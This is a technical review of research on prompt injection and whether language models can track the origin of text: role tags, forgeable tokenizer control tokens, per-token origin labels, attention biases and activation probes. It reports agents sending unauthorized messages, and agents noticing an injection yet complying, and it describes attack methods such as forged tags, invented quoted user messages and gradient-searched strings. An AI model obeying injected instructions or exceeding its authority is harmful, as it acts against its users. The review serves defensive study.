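Pant and colleagues assume that the trusted and untrusted distributions of states overlap at later layers. They argue that if the distributions were completely separate, a model couldn't process user input in the same space as instructions. This doesn't follow, because two sets can share a space without overlapping. For example, even and odd numbers lie on the same line, and the same formula can process both, but no number is both.

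If an application marks every source with tags that outside text can't produce, the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that trusted and untrusted text lead to different states. The last opening tag before a token gives its declared source, and the state at that token almost certainly determines all the tokens up to that point, including the tag. Total variation is therefore 1, and the lowest possible error is zero. An attacker can't change this by imitating the developer's wording, because the imitation still follows a different tag.

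The small transformer that Edelman and colleagues constructed uses ordinary attention heads and, at its safe setting, identifies the declared role perfectly. Shared processing therefore doesn't rule out recovering that role perfectly.

The overlap assumption still holds when trusted and untrusted text can reach the model as the same tokens. This can happen if the prompt has no tags, an attacker can forge tags, or the application puts a web page inside user tags.

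Noise also creates overlap. If two states are a distance m apart and a reader sees them with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the lowest possible error is Φ(−m/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This error is 16% for m = 2σ, 2.3% for m = 4σ and about one in a billion for m = 12σ. Perfect recovery is impossible in all three cases, but the last error is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

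Rounding is a similar limit. Pant and colleagues correctly point out that compressing hidden states to a few bits can reduce total variation but never increase it. However, rounding makes the source ambiguous only if it maps a trusted and an untrusted state to the same value.

The formula also describes the best possible classifier, and real classifiers, such as the linear probes of Ye and colleagues, can do much worse. A model could confuse two sources even if its internal states contain enough information to tell them apart perfectly.

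### Can an attacker forge the tags?

Pant and colleagues argue that role tags don't help because their tokens belong to the shared vocabulary, so an attacker can include them in a message and get the same embeddings. Whether this attack works depends on the tokenizer. Edelman and colleagues describe the intended design, in which only the chat template can insert special tokens. If a user types the name of one, the tokenizer splits it into ordinary tokens. *StruQ* (2024) similarly uses reserved tokens as delimiters and filters their names out of untrusted data.

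Many open models don't work this way by default. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested 256 chat tokenizers from the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public hub. All of them turned the typed name of a control token into the real token, and 99.6% also did so through the template function that serving software uses. Developers can switch on an option that splits these names, but it covers only tokens registered as special, and 56.2% of the models had at least one control token that wasn't. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) surveyed 400 popular chat models and also found that, with the option on, many tokens that mark tool calls could still be forged, as could a role marker in four models.

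Forged tags are therefore a common weakness, but applications can remove it by changing how they tokenize untrusted text. This doesn't require changing the transformer, so the weakness doesn't support a theorem about the architecture. Untrusted text can still imitate a tag using ordinary tokens, but these differ from the real tag's tokens, so the model's states differ too. If the model treats the imitation as a real tag, the error lies in how it uses those states.

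### What the measured distances show

To support the assumption of overlap, Pant and colleagues ran 300 system prompts and 300 user messages through an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They averaged each text's states over all positions and measured the distance between the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD is large when the averaged states are much more similar within each group than between groups.

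They conclude that the distributions overlap substantially at every layer, but MMD can't establish this. *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (2026) gives the inequality

TV ≥ MMD / (2√M),

where M is the largest value of the similarity function, which is 1 for the Gaussian function used here. The last two columns of the table apply this inequality and the error formula to the measured values.

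| Layer | MMD | Total variation is at least | Lowest possible error is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.606 | 0.30 | 35% |
| 8 | 0.908 | 0.45 | 27% |
| 16 | 0.885 | 0.44 | 28% |
| 24 | 0.805 | 0.40 | 30% |
| 31 | 0.755 | 0.38 | 31% |

The measurements put an upper bound on the lowest possible error, which could still be zero at every layer. Suppose all trusted texts led to one state x and all untrusted texts to another state y. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport and Maximum Mean Discrepancies* (2023) gives the squared MMD between two such points as k(x,x) − 2k(x,y) + k(y,y), where k is the similarity function. If k(x,x) and k(y,y) are 1 and k(x,y) is 0.8, the squared MMD is 1 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.4 and the MMD is 0.63. That is close to the measured value at layer 0, even though the two distributions don't overlap and the lowest possible error is therefore zero.

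The comparison also doesn't isolate origin, because system prompts and user messages differ in content. The MMD is already 0.606 at layer 0, where attention hasn't mixed anything yet, so the averaged states reflect only which tokens the texts contain. A better test would put identical passages in different role tags, as Ye and colleagues did to train their probes.

Even after declining from layer 8 onward, the MMD is larger at the last layer (95% confidence interval 0.725 to 0.789) than at the first (0.572 to 0.640). Pant and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the model can't sustain the separation up to the layers that control its output, but a smaller MMD needn't mean a larger error, as the example with two points shows.

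Their behavioural test doesn't show a successful injection either. They tried five attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused every time. The injected text did change the length and wording of some answers, which they acknowledge is not a violation of semantic-faithful control. Their data also don't support their claim that the two models have identical geometry and that Llama's resistance must therefore be a behavioural patch over the same flaw. They report MMD only for Llama, and the vocabulary overlap is 65.7% for Llama and 82.3% for Mistral.

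They cite better evidence from 2023, when Zou and colleagues found nonsense strings that made several models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Those models clearly violated semantic-faithful control, but this doesn't prove that every possible transformer must violate it.

### From attention and training to impossibility

At the position where a model makes a control decision, the output of an attention head is a sum of two parts:

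Σ_trusted A(t,t′) · v_t′ + Σ_untrusted A(t,t′) · v_t′.

Attention weights are positive, so untrusted text nearly always contributes to the model's internal state. A useful model needs this, since it can't summarize a web page without reading it. But untrusted text can change the state without changing the model's decision. Suppose trusted text contributes only to the state's first coordinate, untrusted text contributes only to the second, and the model calls a tool if the first is positive. A web page can shrink the first coordinate by drawing attention away from the trusted text, but it can't change that coordinate's sign.

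The training argument is that examples can cover only finitely many of the endless ways an attacker can express a request, so correct behaviour on those examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. For example, the safe and unsafe settings of Edelman and colleagues' small transformer behave identically on ordinary conversations.

In the last step of the proof, however, Pant and colleagues conclude that the property fails for an untrained encoding because nobody can guarantee that it holds there. Testing a calculator on 10,000 sums can't guarantee that it always adds correctly, but that doesn't mean it will ever make a mistake. A guarantee could also come from analysing the weights instead of testing examples, which is possible for the small constructed transformer but would be much harder for a large trained model.

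### A narrower argument

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) make a more limited claim in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They argue that if an agent receives trusted and untrusted text in one token stream, and uses only the tokens and the model's own computation to decide what counts as a command, an attacker can fool any learned classifier it uses with non-zero probability. Training can lower the rate of successful attacks, they say, but can't provide a deterministic guarantee against them. They add that this doesn't mean every deployment will be compromised or that defences are useless.

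The proof is only a sketch, and it gives little argument for its claim that attackers can always find text that crosses a learned boundary. The "non-zero probability" condition is also easy to meet, because softmax gives every token some probability. A model that samples its output could therefore call a forbidden tool even without an attack. Still, the conclusion is reasonable for security, where a low failure rate on known attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker will find.

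This argument doesn't depend on overlapping hidden states. Bhattarai and Vu require unforgeable labels that a trusted component checks before anything runs, and they require that no text labelled as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands. Secure role tags can supply the labels, but they can't meet the last requirement by themselves, because the model can still follow instructions in text tagged as data.

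### Knowing the source doesn't remove its influence

Even if a model recovered every token's source without error, untrusted text would still affect what it does, and often should. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when the user is available. Noninterference, a classical security property, would rule out these replies because it requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on the user's private data.

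*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested a system in which code outside the model labels every input according to the channel it came through. The model, Gemma 4 26B, receives these labels and strips commands from less trusted inputs before it answers. The labels were correct, but the model didn't always act on them, and injected instructions still succeeded about 6% of the time. In one case, the model was asked to summarize the relationship between two characters and wrote a haiku instead.

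*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a harder case. Someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. The agent may be able to identify exactly where this claim came from and still be unable to tell whether it is true. If a genuine approval and a fabricated one look the same, the agent must pay with the same probability p for both. It pays the attacker with probability p and refuses a legitimate refund with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to one, as they do in the formula of Pant and colleagues when total variation is zero.

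The proof doesn't show that such indistinguishable cases always exist. An agent can often check a claim, for example by asking the user or verifying a digital signature.

Some of the attacks that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested do exploit confusion about the source. Emails that an attacking model refined over several rounds got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorized message in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with less than 1% for unrefined emails. The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message from the user. A reliable source label would show that the quote was part of an email, but a genuine forwarded message would have the same label.

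In another experiment, a colleague's email contained one request that the agent had authority to carry out, such as updating a tracker, and another that it didn't, such as confirming a commitment to an outside company. Both requests came from the same person, so the agent could distinguish them only by the limits of its authority, not by their source. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorized message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the instructions stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

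## Can a model be built to carry an origin label through its layers?

A chat template marks the source of a message once, in its opening tag, and attention must carry that information to every word that follows. Several research teams have changed the transformer so that each token carries its own source label, which the application supplies alongside the text. An attacker can't forge this label by typing, because it isn't a token. Models built this way usually resist injections better than models that rely on tags alone. But the strongest results seem to come from tests in which the labels already singled out the attacker's words.

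### What models learn from tags

Training a model to resist injections doesn't necessarily teach it to use the tags. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-3.5 model that they had trained to resist injections. In each of their 50 test cases, the system prompt set a limit, such as a ban on recommending specific investments, and the user asked for something beyond it. They then added a sentence to either the user's message or the system prompt, telling the model to ignore the limit. Only the operator has the authority to lift the limit, but the trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The original model had refused 100% and 74% of the time. Refusing isn't clearly wrong, since a system prompt that sets a limit and then cancels it is contradictory, but the training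 did make the model less sensitive to who had written the sentence.

Such training usually puts all the attacks in user messages, so a model can learn to recognize them by wording alone. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples, each with user text that could be read as either data or a request. In one, the system prompt asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model has to reply "Hypothetical" instead of answering the question. Only the tests contained attacks, which came from online games and were meant to get past a password check or extract the system prompt. The table gives the share of attacks that the model resisted.

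| Attack | Before training | Harmless examples | With swapped examples added | With a position gap added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

After training on the harmless examples, the model still didn't track roles. It followed certain kinds of tasks, such as checking grammar, wherever they appeared. When Wang and colleagues swapped the system and user text in their validation examples, the output mostly stayed the same, although the swap should have changed which text the model followed. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this.

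The retrained model also relied on another shortcut: it treated whatever was closest to the start of the prompt as the system's instructions. In one test, the attack was meant to make the model begin its reply with a chosen word. The model resisted every time until Wang and colleagues put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction, which lowered its rate of resisting to below 50%. Putting empty filler tokens there also gradually weakened the main instruction, as did changing only its position numbers. Distance from the start was therefore at least part of the cause. This fits the findings of Ye and colleagues, whose role probes gave a high system score to untagged text at the start of a prompt.

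### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues suspect that models fall back on such shortcuts because tags are too weak a signal. Their remedy leaves a gap in the position numbers after the system prompt:

p_i = i for system tokens, and p_i = i + d for all later tokens,

where d is 256 or 512. In a rotary model, these numbers affect only the distances between tokens, so the gap makes the system prompt look far away from the user's message and the model's answer.

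The gap gives the model a cue about origin rather than a full label. With a gap of 512 positions, a token that appears to be 600 positions back could belong to the system prompt if the user's message has 80 tokens, or to the user's message if that has 700. The model would have to judge the distance in relation to the rest of the prompt. The method also marks only one boundary, and an agent's prompt may have dozens.

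The gap nearly doubled resistance to extraction attacks but hardly helped against hijacking. On these four attacks, swapped examples helped at least as much as the gap did, although Wang and colleagues argue that patching the training data only leads to an endless search for the next shortcut. Using both worked better than swapped examples alone, and accuracy on ordinary password checks hardly changed.

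### Adding a label to each token

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, label every token by adding a vector for its source:

x_i = E[t_i] + S[r_i].

E[t_i] is the usual embedding of token t_i, and r_i is that token's source, which can be the system, the user, outside data or the model's own output. S is a table with one learned vector for each source. BERT used similar vectors to distinguish its two input segments.

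With these labels, "delete" starts out as a different vector in a user's message than in a web page, so a single token is enough to identify the declared source before attention mixes information between tokens. The inseparability theorem of Pant and colleagues doesn't apply to this design because the theorem assumes embeddings that are the same for every source.

Wu and colleagues worry that the signal from a few tag tokens will fade in a long text. They label every token, but they add the label only at the input and not again in later layers.

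They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B with and without the labels. The labels raised the average share of attacks that failed by up to 15.75% on a benchmark of indirect injections and by up to 18.68% on a broader benchmark. Later comparisons by other teams found less consistent gains.

### Rotating the data tokens

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, leave instruction tokens alone and rotate the embeddings of data tokens:

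x_i = E[t_i] for instructions, and x_i = R · E[t_i] for data.

The matrix R turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The length stays the same, and the two vectors are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation moves each embedding by √2 times its length. It has no parameters to train, so fine-tuning can't shrink it, although later layers could learn to undo it.

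Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned each of six pretrained models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples with no attacks. They compared the rotation with Wu and colleagues' added label and with an ordinary model that had special tokens around each block and a prompt explaining which part was data.

Their main test inserts an unrelated request into either the instructions or the data. The model should carry it out in the instructions and ignore it in the data. The separation score is

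(requests obeyed in the instructions but not in the data) / (requests obeyed in the instructions).

The table gives this score for four of the models. The last two columns show how often each model obeyed the request when it was in the instructions.

| Model | Separation, tags only | Separation, added label | Separation, rotation | Obeyed in instructions, tags only | Obeyed in instructions, rotation |
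|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

The rotation improved separation in all six models, while the added label helped little or made it worse. The largest gain over tags, 44.1 percentage points, was in Mistral 7B. But with the rotation, that model followed only 25.3% of requests in the instructions, down from 45.0%, so its separation score is based on about a quarter of the examples.

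Llama 3.1 8B became worse at following instructions, with its score falling from 70.3% to 63.0%, although Zverev and colleagues consider Mistral the only model that lost utility. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of answers, the rotated models scored 0.9 to 7.9 points below those with an added label in all six cases. Their scores were closer to those of the models with tags only, so the loss of utility seems modest.

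The rotation also reduced the success of actual injections. On BIPIA, which hides commands in emails, web pages and tables, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a set of attacks that try to make the model print "hacked", it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, though Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each improved there by two percentage points or less.

### Probes of ordinary and rotated models

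Zverev and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to see how far through the model instructions and data can still be told apart. They drew 517 prompts from a dataset in which half the examples had a random instruction in place of their data. A probe that recognized only instruction-like words would often be wrong on these.

With either the rotation or the added label, the probe was 100% accurate on the embeddings. This is almost guaranteed, since the application has just marked every token with its origin. In later layers, accuracy stayed highest in the rotated model, while in the model with the added label it fell to about the level of the model with tags only. In the tags-only model, the probe could not reliably separate instructions from data until several layers in.

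So even an ordinary model develops internal representations that let a probe tell the two parts of the prompt apart. However, position or surrounding text, rather than the tags, could explain much of this result. The instructions always came first, and no prompts had data-like text in the instruction section. The two parts also became separable after several layers in the pretrained model, which had never learned what the tags meant.

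Zverev and colleagues also looked for a direction in the hidden states that marks text as an instruction. In the ordinary model, this direction was active on 39% of the tokens in requests hidden in the data. The rotation reduced that to 15%.

The best evidence that the model acts on the difference is an experiment by Zverev and colleagues. They embedded the hidden requests without rotation, as instructions are embedded, and left the rest of the data rotated. The model then carried out almost twice as many of these requests, although the text was the same.

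However, a rotation could work even if the model doesn't read it as a label. The model learned to recognize commands from unrotated embeddings during pretraining, so rotating the data's embeddings by 90 degrees may just make commands in the data harder to recognize. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to understand rotated text well enough to process it, but never rewards it for obeying that text. Both explanations predict the result of the intervention.

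### Renewing the label at every layer

A label added only at the input becomes weaker relative to the residual stream as the stream grows. Suppose the label has length 1, and the state has length 2 at the start and 100 near the top. Normalization rescales the whole state before each block, so the label's share of the block's input falls from a half to a hundredth. Later blocks can still amplify the label, but they must be trained to do so.

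Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add a new label at every layer:

h′_(i,ℓ) = h_(i,ℓ) + S_ℓ[r_i],

where h_(i,ℓ) is the state at position i as it enters layer ℓ, and each layer has its own table S_ℓ. They add one more label after the last layer. For Llama 3.1 8B with three source levels, this takes 33 × 3 × 4,096, or about 400,000, extra parameters, which is 0.005% of the model.

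Every version of a model received the same two rounds of training, first on ordinary instructions and then on examples with injected commands. The second round used either supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the right answer, or preference training, which shows it a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt.

Simple handwritten attacks rarely worked even without a defence, so Kariyappa and Suh couldn't use them to distinguish the designs. Instead, they used the model's gradients to search for a string of 100 tokens that would make it obey an injected command. Without adversarial training, these attacks succeeded 77.5% of the time against the smallest model and 99.5% against the other two. The table gives the success rates after that training.

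| Model | Second round of training | Delimiter tokens | Label at the input | Label at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | supervised | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | supervised | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | preference | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | supervised | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | preference | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

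Kariyappa and Suh report that labels at every layer make attacks 1.6 to 9.2 times less successful than the next best design. In the last row the factor is only about 1.4, but labels at every layer still do best in all six comparisons. Utility was mostly unaffected. The largest loss was 4.2%, in Llama 3.1 8B after supervised training.

These numbers may understate what an attacker could do with a longer search. The search ran for 50 steps against models with supervised training and 200 steps against those with preference training, and longer searches generally find stronger attacks.

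The improvement also may not come from renewing the label, because 33 label vectors can have more total effect than one. Kariyappa and Suh found that their usual starting vectors were too small for Qwen, whose hidden states are much longer, and that making them five times larger improved the defence. They used the same larger vectors for Qwen's input label but didn't tune the size further, so a stronger input label might close part of the gap.

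DRIP, another design from 2025, replaces the fixed label vector with a learned shift that depends on the untrusted data token. The shift is meant to make the model less likely to treat the token as a command, while keeping the token's content. DRIP also adds a residual path that gives the trusted instruction more influence on the answer.

### Biasing attention by source

The designs so far put the label into the hidden state and leave the model to work out what to do with it. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also build it into the attention formula. They give each token one of four source numbers: 0 for the system, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted content. The label first enters at the input,

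x_i = E[t_i] + α · O[r_i],

where O is a table of source vectors and α is a learned scale that starts at 0.1. The scale is meant to keep the label from fading under normalization. It adds nothing that longer vectors in O couldn't achieve, but Zhang and colleagues expect a single number to be easier to train.

The more important change is to the attention scores:

a_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + B[r_i, r_j].

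B is a four-by-four table with one entry for each pair of sources, shared by every head in every layer. Before the second stage of training, Zhang and colleagues set the entries for user or model tokens attending to untrusted tokens to a large negative number and the rest to zero, and training can then adjust them. The application supplies the source numbers directly at every layer, so mixing in the hidden states can't weaken this part of the label or make it unreadable.

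Adding a bias of b to the attention scores of untrusted tokens multiplies the odds of attending to them by e^b after softmax. If a position attends to one trusted and one untrusted token with equal scores, each gets 50% of the attention. A bias of −4 multiplies the odds for the untrusted token by e^(−4), or 0.018, which reduces its share to 1.8%.

The same bias is much less effective against a long document. If there are 10 trusted tokens and 1,000 untrusted ones, all with equal scores, the untrusted text gets 99% of the attention without a bias and still gets 65% with a bias of −4. With a bias of −10, its share is 0.5%. An attacker can also try to choose words that attract attention, and a score advantage of 4 cancels a bias of −4. A finite bias reduces attention to untrusted text but doesn't block it completely, so it isn't the physical separation between sources that Zhang and colleagues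 describe.

Like a role tag, the label indicates only the declared source of the text. If the model quotes a web page in its answer, the quoted words get the label for the model's own output.

### Results with the attention bias

Zhang and colleagues trained their models in two stages. The first used 105,000 ordinary conversations and problems with source labels, to let the model adapt to its new parts. The second used 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contained an injected command that the model had to ignore. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. SEP is the held-out part of the training benchmark, and the other tests contain different tasks and attack styles.

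| Test | No defence | Same training data, no labels | Full design | Full design with the bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 72.0% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% | 77.8% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% | 89.7% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% | 67.6% |

The design did about equally well in three other models. Its advantage was largest in Mistral 7B on PI-Attack, where attacks succeeded 0.03% of the time, compared with 17.8% under ordinary fine-tuning.

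Removing the bias after training made Llama 3 more vulnerable than it had been with no defence, even though the source vectors were still in its input. The model received the label but didn't act on it. The experiment doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that suppression needs an explicit gate in the attention formula. The bias hid the injected commands during training, so training put little pressure on the model to learn to ignore them using the source vectors. A model trained without the bias might have learned to do so, as Kariyappa and Suh's models apparently did.

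Skipping the first training stage left the attack success rates almost unchanged but made the models much less useful. A judge preferred the full Llama 3 design's answers to the original model's 48.8% of the time, but only 28.7% of the time when the first stage was skipped. Llama 3 with the same fine-tuning but no labels scored 58.1%, so the added parts may have lowered the quality of its answers somewhat. Mistral scored higher with the labels (42.7%) than without them (28.0%).

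Zhang and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and optimizes a string against it for 2,000 steps. The first, the same kind of gradient search that Kariyappa and Suh used, succeeded 50.7% of the time with no defence, 3.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.4% with the full design. For the second, NeuralExec, the rates were 48.4%, 19.7% and 1.6%, though the paper's text gives 0.87% for the last figure. This defence is harder to optimize against than one that relies on wording, because no string can change the label that the application assigns to it.

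### When the whole document is untrusted

These results all depend on what the labels marked. In the training data, Zhang and colleagues put each injected command inside a passage labelled as permitted content, and labelled only the command as untrusted. The data therefore contained no untrusted text that the model needed to use, so ignoring everything with that label was always correct.

The evaluation seems to have worked the same way. The SEP test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues put harmful requests in the untrusted channel, which they describe as the channel for ordinary injections, and left the original task under the other labels. The attack success rate was 0% in all three models tested. They don't say how they labelled the three other test sets, but two consist of classification tasks, which a model can hardly do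 if it can't read the text.

If an application can identify exactly which words are the attack, it doesn't need a special transformer, because deleting those words would also reduce the attack success rate to 0%. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is also unfair, because the model without labels had to find the injected command by itself. The 0% success rate shows that the model can ignore a marked span, even one with unfamiliar wording, but not that it can find a command in a document it has to read.

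An application can identify a web page as external, but not which sentence in it is malicious. For this case, Zhang and colleagues recommend labeling the entire page untrusted. If the user then asks for a summary, every route from the page to the answer passes through an attention link that the bias suppresses. With an infinitely negative bias, the answer couldn't depend on the page's words, and the model would have to refuse or make something up.

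A finite bias lets some content through, but it cannot admit facts while blocking commands, because the same number applies to every untrusted token in every head and layer. Training the model to summarize untrusted pages would presumably push that number back toward zero, and the defence would then have to rely on the source vectors instead.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate untrusted content as well as attacks. They suggest splitting retrieved documents into trusted and untrusted groups, or combining weaker suppression with a detector. Neither fully handles a single page that contains both useful facts and an injected command. Their utility test, AlpacaEval, doesn't measure the loss of legitimate content because it consists of ordinary requests without untrusted documents.

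Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid carrying out an injected command either by processing it as data or by suppressing it. Both count as secure when measured by attack success rate, but only processing preserves the content. A translation of an email that contains the sentence "forward this to your manager", for example, should include that sentence. Hermon and colleagues measured both outcomes in 48 configurations and found a trade-off between security and fidelity across models and defences.

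The rotation and the per-layer labels are tested on the more realistic task. Zverev and colleagues rotate the whole data section, and Kariyappa and Suh give the useful data and the injected command the same label, so their models have to read the labelled text without following any commands in it. Their higher attack success rates therefore can't be compared directly with the near-zero rates of Zhang and colleagues.

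### Survival, readability or training?

An origin label could help because it survives through more layers, because it is easier to read, or because the model is trained to follow it. Survival in the strict sense can't be the main reason, because the injectivity theorem implies that the final state of an ordinary transformer almost certainly still determines the tags, at least in exact arithmetic.

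Readability explains more if the label stays readable in the later layers. In Zverev and colleagues' experiments, the added label was perfectly readable at the input but didn't improve separation. The rotation stayed more readable in later layers and did improve it. Kariyappa and Suh's comparison also suggests this, since their models had identical training and differed only in how they received the label. We can't rule out in either case that the improvement came from the stronger change to the hidden states rather than from the label's readability.

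Training matters about as much as the design of the label. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing delimiters with labels at every layer cut the attack success rate from 77% to 11.3% under supervised training. Keeping the delimiters and switching to preference training cut it to 13%, against an attack with four times as many steps. Combining the labels with preference training cut it to 2.8%. The benefits of a clearer label and better training therefore seem to add up, though a well-trained model can resist most of these attacks with ordinary delimiters.

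Unlike all of these, the attention bias limits what the model can read whether or not the model has learned what the label means. How much it helps is still hard to judge. A fair test would give every design the same training, label whole documents as untrusted, and count an answer as correct only if the model used the document's content without following its commands.

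## Can a defence read origin from activations, or must it be tracked outside the model?

An application can defend against prompt injection without changing the transformer. It can run a detector on the model's hidden states, or it can record where each piece of text came from and limit what the model may do after reading it. Detectors have achieved high scores, but they mostly respond to injected instructions rather than to a text's source. Several also need the application to specify which text is external.

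### Comparing states before and after external text

TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) present in *Get my drift?*, runs the model twice, once on the user's request alone and once on the request followed by the retrieved text. It then subtracts the two states at the last token:

Δ = h(request + external text) − h(request).

Both prompts end by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, so that the last state reflects its current task. A linear classifier then uses Δ to predict whether the external text contained an instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the classifier on harmless instructions inserted into Wikipedia paragraphs and tested it on jailbreaks, harmful requests and coding tasks.

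AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In Llama 3 8B, AUROC rose from 0.738 at layer 0 to 0.994 at layer 23. In each of the six models, the best layer reached at least 0.99.

Even when a detector has a high AUROC, most of its alarms can be false, because attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of harmless inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 attacks and 495 harmless inputs, so about five in six alarms are false.

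Abdelnabi and colleagues write that it is still unclear what the activations capture, but one of their tests narrows this down. They put the same questions into paragraphs either as requests to the model or as a natural part of the text, as in "you may be wondering". In Phi-3 3.8B, the classifier could hardly separate the two versions at layer 7 (0.577) but did so almost perfectly at layer 23 (0.997). The deeper activations therefore differ depending on whether the text asks the model a question or only mentions it.

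The application has to mark where the user's request ends and the external text begins, so TaskTracker doesn't itself establish where the instruction came from. If the same instruction were part of the user's request, it would be in both runs, and the subtraction would largely remove it.

### Probes for injection exposure in agents

An agent reads many tool results in one conversation, and any of them can contain an injection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tests linear probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes read the hidden state just before the agent replies. A moment counts as "exposed" if the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it.

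The training set had 8 combinations of application, attack and system prompt from AgentDojo, and the test set had 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best layer of each model reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The best-layer figures are slightly optimistic because the layer was chosen using the test results.

A probe on Qwen3-8B detected exposure in conversations produced by other models about as well as those models' own probes did. So the signal seems to depend mainly on the text, which any capable model can read, rather than on the attacked agent's internal state.

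An agent can have this signal in its activations and still obey the attacker. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites an analysis by Dong, Liu and colleagues of 634 moments at which the probe correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it didn't discuss the risk at all.

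Dong, Liu and colleagues therefore use the probe to trigger the insertion of a short passage of reasoning about injections before the model continues. This reduced the attack success rate on difficult AgentDojo settings from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero in Qwen3.5-27B.

### Four possible targets

Suppose an email asks an agent to forward an invoice to a stranger. A detector that raises an alarm could be responding to any of four things:

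- **Untrusted origin:** the text came from outside, as a harmless newsletter would.
- **Presence of an instruction:** the text asks for something to be done.
- **Perceived role:** the model represents the text as a user's, which role probes try to measure.
- **Compromise:** the model is about to forward the invoice.

An email that says "please bring your laptop on Thursday" has an untrusted origin and contains an instruction, but it isn't an attack on the agent. The model may recognize and refuse the instruction in an obvious attack.

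The exposure probes are meant to detect injected instructions. Many of their negative examples also come right after a tool result, so recognizing external text wouldn't be enough to score well. We can therefore infer little from their success about whether the hidden states record origin.

### What remains after controlling for position, length and formatting

The negative examples in such tests are usually other moments from attacked conversations, which differ from the attacks in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. To test how much this matters, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that can be computed without access to the model, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output (*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, October 2026). It reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar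 applications and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, almost as good as the probes.

Testing on new attacks and applications doesn't expose this shortcut if the same pattern runs through the whole benchmark. Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with inputs from the same point in the same task: a "clean twin", which leaves out the injection, and a "look-alike", which keeps the attack's formatting but replaces its request with a harmless notice. They also tested harmless instructions addressed to human readers, and attacks without the special formatting.

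They retrained the probes with clean twins, look-alikes and unformatted attacks, and switched to a better-regularized classifier. The table gives medians over six models. Percentages are the shares of inputs flagged at the default threshold.

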